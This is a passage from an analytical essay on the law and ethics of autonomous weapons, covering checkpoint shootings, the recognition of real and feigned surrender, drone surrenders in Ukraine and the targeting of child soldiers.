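In Afghanistan, the UN counted 205 civilian deaths in such incidents from 2008 to 2013, or 7% of the civilians killed by Afghan government and international forces. *Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints* (Oppel, 2010) reported that American and NATO troops killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 between the summer of 2009 and the following March. General Stanley McChrystal, their commander, told his troops that, to his knowledge, none of the people they had shot "has proven to have been a real threat to the force" (quoted in *Candor*, Talking Points Memo). His remark doesn't cover bombers who set off their explosives before anyone fired, or those whom the checkpoints deterred.

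### The killing of Nicola Calipari

On 4 March 2005, American soldiers at a roadblock near Baghdad airport fired on a car and killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer. He was travelling with Giuliana Sgrena, a journalist whose release from kidnappers he had just arranged. US Army investigators called his death a "tragic accident", found no negligence and recommended no disciplinary action, according to DVIDS's *Investigation Finds Italian Officer's Death a 'Tragic Accident'* (2005).

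The details in the investigation's report are harder to reconcile with the absence of blame. Human Rights Watch (2005) pointed out that the soldiers were running a "blocking position", which turns cars away without searching them, and that their written procedures gave no guidance on how to do that. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had trained them for it before they reached Iraq. The soldiers had put out no warning signs or rubber speed bumps, although a senior officer had told Human Rights Watch in 2003 that the army was already learning to use signs and barriers. The investigators recommended giving drivers a clearer signal, running a campaign to teach Iraqis how to behave at checkpoints, and having soldiers consider what a driver might see.

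The Washington Times (2005) reported that Italy agreed the killing was accidental but blamed "stress and inexperience". Italian investigators called the car's speed "irrelevant". But speed does matter, because a faster car leaves everyone less time to react. It is weak evidence of intent, though, if nobody has told the driver to slow down.

### What better procedures achieved

In 2006 Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, the second-ranking American commander in Iraq, tried to reduce the shootings. He ordered senior commanders to investigate every serious casualty, Oneindia (2006) reported. His staff tested brighter lasers, planned advice for Iraqi drivers, and made videos to explain that an erratic driver might be a mother distracted by a car full of children. In June he said deaths had fallen from seven a week to about one, but the leaked logs cast doubt on this.

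The Afghan figures are more encouraging, though hard to interpret. Deaths rose from 36 in 2009 to 45 in 2010 despite tighter rules. Commanders issued new escalation-of-force procedures in 2012, and deaths fell to 14 that year from 38 in 2011. They rose to 31 in 2013, when Afghan forces caused most of them, and the Harvard clinic suspected that nobody had passed the reforms on to those forces. The UN did not adjust its counts for the number of troops or the pace of fighting, so better procedures may explain only part of the fall in 2012. The figures also do not separate the effects of signs, lasers and training. The best reason to expect speed bumps to help is still that a slower car takes longer to reach the checkpoint, which gives soldiers more time to judge it.

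### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent detector would mostly flag innocent drivers, because so few cars carry bombs. Suppose that 1 car in 10,000 has a bomb, and that a detector is right 99% of the time about cars with bombs and 99% of the time about cars without them. Of a million cars:

- 100 carry bombs, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,999.

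That makes 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are true, or about 1 in 100. A soldier or robot that fired at every alarm would attack about a hundred innocent cars for each bomber.

More information changes these odds. Chiarelli wanted his soldiers to "count heads", because few if any suicide car bombers had a passenger. Suppose that 90% of bombers drive alone, compared with 40% of other drivers. Suppose also that on some days reliable intelligence raises the share of cars carrying bombs on one road to 1 in 100. If the detector's mistakes have nothing to do with how many people are in the car, the chance that an alarm is true becomes:

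| | Alarm only | Alarm, driver alone | Alarm, car has passengers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day (1 car in 10,000) | 1% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Day of the warning (1 car in 100) | 50% | 69% | 14% |

The intelligence matters more than anything the soldier can see. When it changes, a lone driver who sets off the alarm can be probably harmless on Monday and probably a bomber on Tuesday. This is a small, calculable case of the open-endedness that critics describe. The numbers would also go out of date, because an enemy who learns that soldiers count the people in a vehicle can add a passenger.

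Repeated warnings provide less evidence of hostile intent than they seem to. Imagine that a harmless driver ignores any one signal 10% of the time, while a bomber ignores all of them. If each lapse were independent, only 1 harmless driver in 1,000 would ignore three signals in a row, and on an ordinary day the chance that a driver who did so was a bomber would be about 9%. But a driver whose brakes have failed can't obey any of the signals. If every lapse had a cause that lasted through all three signals, ignoring three would be no stronger evidence than ignoring one, and the chance would be only 0.1%. The escalation procedure can therefore make a soldier much surer than the evidence justifies.

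### Reading the driver's mind

An army lawyer explained to the Harvard clinic how troops interpret a car that keeps speeding after a warning shot: "they've seen my shot, they know my rules, they are purposefully violating them". The troops are making assumptions about what the driver perceived, knows and intends. If he hasn't heard the shot, doesn't know the rules or can't stop, he may not be violating them on purpose.

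The philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello argued in 2012 that where civilians may be present, someone has to work out who is a combatant, and "this frequently requires the attribution of intention". They added that people predict what others will feel and do partly by drawing on their own emotions, which a system without emotions can't do.

The first part of the argument fits the checkpoint record well. To consider what the driver might see, as the advice recommends, is to attribute mental states more carefully. The same difficulty arises away from roads, where a man digging at night may be planting a bomb or, as the army manual points out, farming then to avoid the heat.

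The part about emotion is weaker. It rules out only one of the methods an emotionless machine might use. A machine with good records of how often drivers miss signals could allow for failed brakes without having been frightened in a car. Bello himself has worked on programs that attribute beliefs and intentions. Emotion also misleads people. Peace Science Digest's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints Even More Dangerous for Civilians in Iraq* summarises Thomas Gregory's study of 154 declassified incident reports from Iraq. He found that soldiers' feelings and racial assumptions helped make ordinary bad driving look like hostile intent.

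### Can a robot afford to wait?

Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, list freedom from emotion as an advantage of military robots. Ronald Arkin, who proposed the ethical governor, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that robots might eventually cause fewer civilian casualties than human soldiers do. One of his reasons is that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire while someone's identity is uncertain.

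This reply is strong at a checkpoint, because a robot posted well ahead of the soldiers could let a car drive right up to it. If the driver had missed the signs, he would probably stop and nobody would be hurt. If he had a bomb, the army would lose a machine. His next few seconds of driving would usually show whether he was a threat, so the robot wouldn't need to know what he was thinking.

The reply fails when waiting endangers other people. Under US rules, a threat to other designated persons also counts as hostile intent, and a checkpoint often has soldiers behind it and civilians queuing in front. Chiarelli described a gunner near Fallujah who fired on an approaching car that turned out to be full of explosives. He said "a whole bunch of people" would have died if the troops had not reacted.

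Suppose a bomb would kill 20 bystanders, and shooting would save them but kill everyone in the car. By a crude count, shooting a lone driver would save more innocent lives on average if the chance of a bomb were above about 5%. For a car with four people in it, all innocent if there is no bomb, the chance would have to be above about 17%. On an ordinary day, the chance of a bomb after an alarm is well below both thresholds, so the robot should still wait. On the day of the warning, it should fire at the lone driver, where the chance is 69%, but not at the car with four people, where it is 14%. The law sets no such threshold, and nobody at a real checkpoint would know these percentages. But once bystanders are at risk, the robot again needs the context that waiting was supposed to make unnecessary.

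The benefit of waiting doesn't depend on autonomy either. A soldier operating the forward robot by remote control would be just as safe from the blast, and could speak to the driver through a loudspeaker. Being safe doesn't guarantee that an operator will be patient, though. The Predator crew who misjudged the convoy in Uruzgan were safe in Nevada, but they believed the special forces team was in danger.

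## How can real surrender be told from feigned surrender?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) argued in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that recognising surrender is harder for a machine than finding the enemy in the first place, even though a surrendering soldier, unlike most drivers who speed towards a checkpoint, is trying to communicate. The law protects the soldier once he has clearly surrendered.

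### What a weapon would have to recognise

Sparrow suggested that a weapon might find an enemy soldier by looking for a heat signature the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. To tell that the soldier is surrendering, it also has to recognise actions such as dropping his rifle, leaving cover and raising his hands. In 2015 computer vision worked poorly in smoke, in poor light and with moving cameras. It has improved a great deal since, so this is the most dated part of the argument.

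The second difficulty he raises is that surrender signals vary. A tank crew surrenders by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out on top. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag while its crew comes on deck. For aircraft in combat, Sparrow found no widely agreed signal, but *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* lists waggling the wings as one.

Even the white flag is ambiguous. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, point out that it traditionally expresses a wish to negotiate, and that several states reject it as a sign of surrender. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War of 1982, Argentine fire killed a British lieutenant and two soldiers when they went forward to accept what they took to be a surrender. The incident is disputed. Apparently one group of Argentines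 was trying to surrender and another was not, so the shooting may not have involved trickery.

Because the signals vary so much, Sparrow concluded that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. He identified three:

1. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's power.
2. He intends the enemy to see this.
3. He intends to make it so plain that an enemy who failed to see it would be negligent or unreasonable.

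The third intention explains how a gesture can change someone's legal and moral status. Sparrow borrowed an idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that some statements bring about what they describe. Saying "I promise" makes a promise, and a soldier who sincerely signals surrender surrenders by doing so. He is no longer a lawful target, even though all he has done is raise his hands.

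An intention to surrender is harder to communicate to a machine. A soldier facing infantry knows roughly what they can see and hear. If he faces an unfamiliar drone, he can't tell whether it can detect shouting, a white cloth or open hands in the dark, so he can't judge whether he has made his intention clear.

### The bind that perfidy creates

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Iraqis pretended to surrender to US Marines and opened fire when the Marines approached. Marines died in at least two such ambushes, according to Jasutis and colleagues. As a result, American troops became far more likely to shoot Iraqi soldiers who did not behave correctly while surrendering, which endangered Iraqis who sincerely wanted to give up.

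If a weapon spares everyone who signals surrender, enemy troops can feign it by raising their hands whenever the weapon comes within range and picking up their rifles once it has gone. If the weapon discounts the signal, it will kill people who have surrendered. The law allows an attack on people who signal surrender when it is reasonable to conclude that they are pretending, but Sparrow thought telling real from feigned intentions was much harder than recognising the signal.

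Experience is of limited help to the weapon. If a unit raises its hands, starts shooting and later raises its hands again, the weapon has to establish with confidence that both surrenders are false before it attacks. Soldiers who surrender and then return to the fight may also have an innocent reason. A robot usually can't take prisoners, and Sparrow argued that soldiers who surrender to one may take up arms again if nobody collects them within a reasonable time. On video this could look much like a trick.

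Human soldiers have the same problem, and they handle it largely by controlling what the other side can do. Jasutis and colleagues advise troops to keep their guns aimed at people who are surrendering, have them put down their weapons before approaching, make them walk slowly, and then restrain and search them. In Mosul in 2017, Islamic State fighters feigned surrender to carry out a mass suicide attack. Iraqi forces told them to come out in small groups, and they refused. A surrender has to be unconditional, so their refusal showed that they were not surrendering, whatever they intended.

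A machine with a loudspeaker could give the same orders, but searching people is harder, so the dilemma is hardest for weapons that operate far from any soldiers. Even there, unless someone who feigns surrender goes on to shoot someone, sparing him is mainly a military disadvantage, as it was for the checkpoint robot that was able to wait.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Sparrow proposed three standards that a weapon might have to meet. To see how they differ, suppose that soldiers in the field wrongly attack 10 of every 100 enemies who surrender, and that soldiers who took every reasonable care would wrongly attack 3. Both figures are invented.

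| Standard | Wrongful attacks allowed per 100 surrenders | Reason for choosing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual soldiers | 10 | Replacing soldiers with weapons that do better would save lives |
| Soldiers doing all that one can reasonably expect | 3 | An army owes surrendered enemies the same care whether it sends a person or a machine |
| Near perfection | Almost none | Surrendered enemies have a right not to be attacked, and machine accuracy has no obvious upper limit |

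Sparrow did not choose between the two standards. The first depends partly on how negligent soldiers are, so an army whose troops don't bother to look for surrender could field a worse machine. The argument for near perfection doesn't account for cases where even the best machine would lack the information it needs, such as when a wall hides the gesture or a trickster behaves exactly like a sincere man.

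The middle standard fits the law best, because the law also protects people an attacker should have recognised as out of the fight. But applying even the lowest standard would require knowing how often soldiers attack people who are surrendering, and there seems to be no reliable figure. Few victims can report these attacks, and the soldiers responsible have good reason not to.

### Beacons and human permission

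Radio beacons that broadcast an agreed signal could make surrender easier to recognise. Sparrow thought it plausible to equip ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles with them, but not every infantry soldier in the world, let alone insurgents and militias.

Sparrow's deeper concern was that a beacon removes the need for the weapon to recognise raised hands only if everyone without an active beacon remains a lawful target. A soldier whose beacon was lost or broken could then no longer surrender to a machine. Sparrow thought it debatable whether such a rule would be acceptable. Armies may not order that there be no survivors, but no policy can guarantee that the other side will understand every attempt to surrender.

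Beacons don't prevent perfidy either, since anyone can switch one on and keep fighting. A related proposal, *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), would give medical units and wounded soldiers electronic emblems that an authority could issue and revoke individually. It acknowledges that preventing misuse would become even more important. Revocation might suit a hospital that an army had used as a barracks, but it would be a harsh penalty for feigned surrender, because the soldiers couldn't use a beacon to give up later, when they meant it.

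The weapon could also ask a human for permission. If it asks only when it detects a possible surrender, it will attack without asking whenever it misses one. If it asks before every attack, it can't work when the enemy jams its communications or when events move too fast for people. Sparrow added that such a weapon would no longer be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. These are good reasons for an army to dislike the idea, but someone mainly concerned with the surrendering soldier may find the loss of speed acceptable.

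Asking a human for permission also helps only if the human gives the right answer. US military logs published by WikiLeaks describe an Apache helicopter crew in Iraq who attacked a truck and then reported that two insurgents had come out of it wanting to surrender. A military lawyer advised that people "cannot surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets", and the crew killed them. The crew had recognised the surrender, but the legal advice was mistaken. Jasutis and colleagues cite the scholar Adam Roberts, who called it "dogmatic and wrong".

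### Does the law ask for mind-reading?

*Bombs, Bots* answers Sparrow's argument about intentions by pointing out that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so it is up to him to make that intention clear. The article adds that the usual gestures of surrender come with acts that leave him less able to fight, such as putting down his weapon. A machine could therefore look for these acts without having to infer his intentions.

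This reply has some support from a legal test that *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (Buchan, 2018) derives from state practice. Under the test, the person must have done something that clearly shows he no longer intends to fight, the other side must reasonably be able to notice it in the circumstances, and he must have submitted unconditionally. An observer can judge all three largely from the person's conduct.

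The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach to a killing during the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Tamás Kaszás, who led a group of insurgents, had a hidden handgun. After a companion urged him to give it up, he argued with an officer and then drew the gun from his pocket, and the officer's men shot him. He may have been about to hand it over or to fire it. The court said his intentions were unknown, so it relied on his actions and found that he had not clearly surrendered.

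The reply also makes the problem of perfidy easier. The law permits an attack on someone who is faking surrender but doesn't require one, so a weapon could lawfully spare everyone who gives a clear signal and never try to detect a trick. An army might not want a weapon that any enemy could stop by raising his hands, so on this point Sparrow's objection is mostly about military usefulness.

It works less well for people who can't give a clear signal or whose signal is hard to separate from what others are doing.

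**Wounded soldiers.** An unconscious man can't raise his hands, but the law still protects him if his wounds have left him unable to defend himself. *Bombs, Bots* stresses that even a terrible wound doesn't protect someone who fights on, so the weapon has to assess what he can still do. A man lying still beside a rifle may be unconscious, hiding or taking aim. The article relies on the Rendulic rule, under which an attacker is judged by what he could reasonably have known. That is a good defence for a pilot who makes one fast pass, but a weaker one for a drone strike if the drone hovers over the people it has just hit and has time to observe them.

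The article concedes in a note that a weapon certain to kill every enemy soldier would break the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. Autonomous weapons therefore arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, unless their users restrict them in some other way, for example to single strikes, so that they can't hit anyone they have already wounded.

The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I says that a soldier taken by surprise can surrender by raising his arms "even though he may still be carrying weapons". Software that required raised hands and no rifle would miss him. It might also miss someone in a trench who can show only one hand without exposing himself to fire.

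The law doesn't expect attackers to see everything. In the Gulf War of 1991, American tanks fitted with ploughs filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had tried to surrender. A US report responded that soldiers must communicate a surrender when the other side can receive and act on it. If the same reasoning applied to machines without limit, an army could reduce its duties by buying weapons with worse cameras. *Bombs, Bots* rejects that conclusion, arguing that a system's limitations restrict where its users may deploy it but don't excuse them from their duties.

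**Groups.** Jasutis and colleagues describe 40 soldiers who lay down their weapons 200 metres from the enemy's trenches and start walking towards them. At 50 metres, 20 of the soldiers begin to run. They may be attacking or escaping fire from their own side. It also matters whether anyone told them to walk. If the context suggests a trick, the runners become lawful targets. The other 20 remain protected if they clearly still mean to surrender.

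Real and feigned surrender look the same, and an image of the men running does not show the facts that could distinguish them, such as an order shouted a minute earlier or shots from behind. The task also gets harder with more people. If a weapon classifies each person correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it misclassifies at least one of 40 people is about 33%. In practice the errors may not be independent, since one cloud of smoke might make it misclassify many people at once.

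### What tests have measured

Published tests of automatic surrender recognition are hard to find, though armies and manufacturers may have done some in private. *Bombs, Bots* states that existing platforms can recognise some surrender gestures, but its supporting note says only that certain South Korean systems "are claimed" to do so. The note gives no error rate.

*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) includes surrender and people out of the fight among recognition problems that it rates from easy to difficult, "but not impossible". Its worked example is a much simpler task, in which software finds Red Cross markings on the tents and trucks of a military hospital.

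Research on drones that recognise gestures in rescue work is closer to the task. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation"*, re-examined a system with nearly perfect reported accuracy. Its developers had randomly split the video frames into training and test sets, so the same people appeared in both. The score therefore didn't show how well the system would recognise a stranger's gestures, and a surrendering enemy is almost always a stranger. A useful test would need unfamiliar people in varied uniforms, with smoke, obstacles and groups, and with some participants trying to deceive the system.

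### Surrendering to drones in Ukraine

Soldiers have surrendered to uncrewed aircraft since at least 1991. During the Gulf War, Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island signalled to the battleship Missouri's low-flying drone that they wanted to give up. Coalition troops later landed and took them prisoner.

Ukraine set up a procedure for surrendering to drones in 2022, as part of a programme called "I Want to Live". *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023), an analysis by two US military lawyers in Articles of War, describes the steps. A Russian soldier contacts a hotline and receives instructions for a meeting place. When the drone arrives, he keeps it in sight and raises both hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, then flies it slowly towards Ukrainian soldiers, who take him into custody.

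A person reads the signal at every step. Jasutis and colleagues note that the operators are Ukrainians, not software, and that anyone using AI would first have to establish whether it could interpret surrender. The number of people who have surrendered this way is unclear. By early 2023 Ukraine's defence ministry had counted 1.2 million inquiries to the programme, but the video it had released confirmed only that at least one soldier had used the drone procedure successfully.

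Lawyers disagree about when such a surrender takes effect. Some think nobody can surrender to an aircraft, because its crew can't take prisoners, so the Russian would remain a lawful target until he reached the soldiers. The Articles of War analysis supports the more common view that whether someone can surrender to an aircraft depends on the circumstances. It compares the drone's operator to a single infantryman sent to escort prisoners back. The drone doesn't need to be armed, since soldiers can surrender to an unarmed medic.

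Software could probably handle this procedure, because most of the ambiguity is removed before the drone takes off. The two sides have agreed on the place and the gesture, and the soldier knows who is watching and what he has to do. A soldier surprised by a drone in a trench has made no such arrangement.

By 2026 ground robots had also become common at the front. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*, reports that Ukraine's robots made 31,398 runs in October alone. Most robots on both sides were still remotely controlled in May, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot*. The operators in that video needed a frightened 77-year-old woman to trust an approaching machine, so they attached a message to it that read "grandma, sit down".

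Robots have also helped bring about surrenders. In October 2026 Ukraine said an operation in the Donbas had led to the capture of more than 250 Russians. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report that during one assault Ukrainian forces dropped robots with heavy guns more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines and controlled them from distant command centres. CNN could not verify the claim or the accompanying video, which shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding the prisoners in a forest. Some of the prisoners said they had been eating bark and grass, so hunger probably did as much as the robots to make them give up.

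A surrender can fail even when a human operates the uncrewed system. *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), a booklet by the humanitarian organisation Geneva Call, lists attacks on people who have clearly expressed an intention to surrender among the typical violations involving such systems. The soldier's own side may also attack a soldier who tries to surrender. Euromaidan Press reports in *Russian drone kills own soldier attempting to surrender to Ukraine* that Ukraine's military has accused a Russian drone operator of killing a Russian soldier who was trying to surrender.

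Surrendering soldiers may have to travel farther to reach custody as robots replace infantry. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Ukraine made such an attack in the autumn of 2026, and that Russian drones stopped the robots. The operators of such a force could still recognise raised hands on their screens, but a Russian who surrendered to it would have to cross open ground in view of both sides' drones before anyone could search him or take him to safety.

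## What should follow when the armed person is a child?

A surrender changes a soldier's legal status, so an attacker who recognises it knows not to fire. Recognising that a child is taking part in the fighting gives an attacker much less guidance. The child can be a lawful target, yet most people think that soldiers should try hard not to kill children. A weapon could therefore classify a child correctly and still do something terrible by firing.

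### The girl with the goats

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later helped create the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes such a case in *Army of None* (2018). His team was watching an Afghan village from a mountainside when a farmer spotted them. A girl of five or six then came up from the village with two goats and walked a long, slow loop around the soldiers, often glancing at them. They heard chirping, which they took for her whistling to the goats. They realised later that it came from a radio, and that she had been reporting their position to the Taliban. Soon after she left, Taliban fighters arrived and the team fought them.

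The soldiers later discussed what they would do if it happened again, and nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre told the story in a radio interview in April 2018, the month Michigan Public (2018) covered his book. He argued that the law sets no minimum age for a target and that scouting for the enemy counts as taking part in hostilities, so a machine designed to obey the law of war would have shot her.

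That goes slightly too far, because the law permits an attack on a scout but doesn't require one. A machine would have shot her only if it had also been instructed to attack every lawful target it found. There was also room for doubt at the time, since the soldiers had not yet recognised the radio and a child who comes across armed strangers might well keep looking at them. An attacker in doubt must treat a person as a civilian, so a cautious machine might have spared her without considering her age.

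Scharre's point is stronger if we imagine the radio in plain view. The soldiers would have had little doubt about what she was doing, but they almost certainly still wouldn't have fired. A machine could also have held fire by following a crude rule. Most five-year-olds are little more than a metre tall, so a ban on firing at anyone that small would have protected her whatever she was carrying. The soldiers didn't need to be given this rule, whereas a machine would have it only if its designers had thought of it.

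### Sierra Leone, 2000

Restraint can also be dangerous for soldiers. In August 2000 a militia called the West Side Boys, many of them children, captured an 11-man British patrol in Sierra Leone. According to Brookings' *Caution Children at War*, the patrol was captured because its commander was unwilling to fire on armed children.

Other accounts explain the capture differently. RTÉ's *Major blamed for capture of British troops* reports that the Ministry of Defence blamed the major in charge for leaving the patrol's authorised route. According to The Independent, the militia's leader was angry that the soldiers had entered his territory without permission, and was drunk when he ordered their capture. Neither account mentions any reluctance to shoot.

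These explanations are compatible. The wrong turning explains why the patrol was there, and the leader's anger explains why his fighters seized it, but neither explains why the soldiers did not fight their way out. Reluctance to kill children may have been part of the reason, and so may the size of the force around them. The claim about reluctance needs better support before anyone treats it as the cause.

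The militia released five of the soldiers, and British forces rescued the other six in September. Brookings gives estimates of 25 to 150 enemy dead in the rescue. If the commander did hold fire to spare children, his restraint may not have reduced the number who died in the end.

### Does the law demand more restraint?

International law makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15 or use them in hostilities. *Do Child Soldiers Remain Civilians?* (Nicholson, 2016) sets out and then questions the traditional view that the prohibition has no effect on when an enemy may attack these children. On this view, soldiers may have moral reasons to treat a child differently, but the child has no legal right to such treatment.

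Whether a recruited child counts as a member of an enemy force or as a civilian matters most when the child isn't fighting. Armies generally treat members of an enemy force as targets even when they are asleep. If a recruited child remained a civilian, an attacker could fire on the child only while the child was taking part in hostilities. In *Targeting Child Soldiers*, the legal scholar Mégret questions the traditional view. He argues that because recruiting children is a crime, those who attack them may not be entirely blameless, especially if the children are not participating in hostilities.

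Provost and Wijenayake argue in *Collateral kids* that when attackers weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, harm to a child should count for more than harm to an adult. This would help children who live near a target but not a child with a rifle, whose death doesn't enter the calculation on the traditional view.

Many children in armed groups do not fight. The United Nations' *Children and armed conflict* (2026) reports that monitors verified the recruitment and use of 6,607 children in 2025, and that the true scale is larger. In Afghanistan, the Central African Republic and Colombia together, they verified 809 cases and recorded 184 of those children (23%) in combat roles. A weapon that treated everyone in a camp as a fighter would therefore put many cooks and porters at risk.

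Lawyers have written little about this. A page from the Royal Society of Canada calls it "something international lawyers would rather not talk about". Armies have had to improvise, and in March 2017 Canada became the first to publish a doctrine on child soldiers. According to the Canadian Armed Forces (2017), the doctrine followed discussions with Roméo Dallaire, the general who commanded UN peacekeepers during the Rwandan genocide. It deals mainly with encounters and, The Guardian reports, recognises both that an armed child can be as dangerous as an adult and that the child is a victim. Legion Magazine quotes its instruction that troops should "seek to de-escalate confrontations" with child soldiers. This is sensible advice for a soldier, but a programmer implementing it would have to work out what de-escalation means for each kind of encounter.

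### Is a child less liable to be killed?

Philosophers call a person liable to be killed if killing them would not violate their rights. On the usual theory, combatants are liable because they threaten others, and a child with a rifle does that as much as anyone.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan rejects this theory. Someone who fights back against a murderer also poses a threat, but doesn't thereby lose the right to live. McMahan (2006), in *Child Soldiers*, argues that people are liable if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat. Suppose someone secretly drugs a man, who then loses control of himself and sets out to kill a woman. She can save herself by killing either of them. Nearly everyone would say she should kill the person who drugged the man. McMahan concludes that the drugged man is no more liable than a bystander, though he admits to an intuition that she could kill him if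 she had no other way to survive.

Some child soldiers resemble the drugged man. McMahan imagines armed men who force an eight-year-old boy to kill his best friend in front of the other villagers, then abduct and indoctrinate him, and a few years later send him into battle on drugs. But he doubts that most child soldiers lack all responsibility, and he sees little difference between a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old. He therefore regards child soldiers as liable to a reduced degree, and thinks soldiers with a just cause should generally accept more risk to avoid harming them.

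McMahan makes an exception when either the soldier or the child must die. Even a little responsibility on the child's part may then be decisive, so justice does not require the soldier to sacrifice himself. The remaining reason to hold fire is mercy towards someone who has "hardly had a chance at life", and McMahan thinks such mercy may not be a duty.

Sutherland (2023), in *The Spectrum of Liability to Defensive Harm*, replies that a case with only two possible outcomes doesn't show that liability is all or nothing. She adds a third outcome, so that a soldier facing a child who points a gun at him can either shoot at no risk to himself or wrestle the child to the ground at a moderate risk of injury. She argues that he owes it to the child to wrestle, even if he breaks an arm doing so, and that we would blame him for shooting. If the attacker were a fully responsible adult, wrestling would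 be merciful but not required.

Her argument relies on our readiness to blame the soldier. That doesn't quite establish a duty of justice, since people also blame others for being merciless. But the two philosophers agree on most practical cases. Both would have the soldier take some risk for the child but allow him to kill if he would otherwise die.

A robot has no life to lose, so that last permission does not apply when the child threatens only the robot. On either view, the robot should put up with being shot at. As at the checkpoint, the decision becomes difficult again when other people are in danger.

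### Estimating age

To apply these conclusions, a machine would first have to recognise that someone might be a child. It could identify small children by height if it could tell them from crouching adults, but height is much less useful for teenagers, many of whom are as tall as adults. A face carries more information, but distance, darkness or a scarf can hide it.

A rule can allow for errors in estimated age by setting the threshold for attack above 15. Suppose that the estimates are right on average and follow a bell curve around the true age with standard deviation $\sigma$, so that about two-thirds fall within $\sigma$ years of it. If no more than 1 in 100 children who are almost 15 may be mistaken for someone old enough to be fired on, the weapon must not fire on anyone whose estimated age is below $15 + 2.33\sigma$.

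| Standard deviation of the estimates | Estimated age below which the weapon must hold fire | 19-year-old fighters spared | 25-year-old fighters spared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 22.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 5 years | 26.6 | 94% | 63% |

The errors are invented, but the pattern would hold for any age estimator that is often wrong by several years. A rule meant to protect 14-year-olds also protects most 19-year-old soldiers. Many regular soldiers are between 18 and 20, as McMahan notes, so an army might find the weapon nearly useless.

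The rule would also leave out many children. According to Human Rights Watch, over 30% of reported recruitment cases in Colombia involved children aged 10 to 14, so most of the others were probably 15 or older. An air strike there in August 2026 killed three minors, whose ages El Litoral's *Colombia* (2026) gives as 15, 15 and 16. An under-15 rule would not have protected any of them, even if applied without error. Raising the limit to 18 would cover them but would add three years to each threshold in the table.

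### Coercion and the choice of response

Coercion is harder to detect than age, because threats made months earlier leave no visible sign. An observer also cannot assume that a child was coerced. Sutherland points out that many child soldiers enlist voluntarily, though poverty and promises of money may have influenced them.

Sutherland proposes presuming, as a rule of thumb, that anyone under 18 has reduced responsibility. If the rules of engagement included this presumption, neither soldiers nor machines would have to judge each child's history. The rule would not help adults whom an armed group has forced to fight, though they may be no more responsible than children. She accepts this drawback because soldiers can't generally presume that adults have reduced responsibility.

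The machine must then choose what to do. Sutherland's soldier can wrestle a child to the ground, but a flying drone can't capture anyone. It can leave, or give a warning if it carries a loudspeaker. An army that buys a drone able only to shoot or fly away has made part of the moral decision in advance.

Designers could rank the responses, for example by having the machine withdraw if it can, warn if it can't, and fire only to save someone's life. Applying this ranking still requires understanding the situation. If Scharre's team had been guarding a convoy in the valley, leaving might have exposed other people to attack. Detaining the girl could have brought her family up the mountain, and frightening her away would not have stopped her from reporting what she had already seen. The team had to predict what each response would lead to, and knowing her age didn't help them do that.

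### Which rules could opponents exploit?

As with feigned surrender, an enemy who learns a fixed rule can take advantage of it.

| Rule | What the machine must establish | How an opponent could exploit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never fire on anyone who may be under 15 | Whether the person might be that young | Give the weapons to children |
| Fire on a possible child only to save a life | Whether an attack on someone is imminent | Use children as scouts and porters |
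| Do not bomb a camp known to contain recruited children | What intelligence says about the camp | Keep children near the commanders |

Colombian officials have argued over the third kind of rule. In November 2025, after air strikes had killed at least 12 minors that year, the country's human rights ombudswoman asked President Gustavo Petro to suspend strikes on groups that might include minors. He answered that "if strikes are suspended mafia bosses will recruit more children", according to AP's *Human rights office calls on Colombia to suspend airstrikes*. His claim is plausible but hard to test. The UN verified the recruitment and use of 371 children in Colombia in 2025, so the strikes didn't stop recruitment, but nobody knows how many more children the groups would have recruited without them.

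The following September, under a new president, a Bogotá family court temporarily barred the military from bombing targets where it had "reasonably verifiable information" that recruited children were present (Alsema, *Judge orders Colombia's military to suspend air strikes on illegal armed groups*, 2026). The military could proceed only after taking precautions and establishing that no less harmful option would work. Two weeks later the court lifted the suspension but required extra care where minors were present, according to Pulzo's *Juzgado levantó suspensión de bombardeos, aunque presencia de menores deja gran pero* (2026). Europa Press' *Un tribunal revoca la suspensión parcial de la política de bombardeos* (2026) reports that a higher court revoked that ruling on 28 October, the day officials confirmed that the new government's strikes had killed eight minors.

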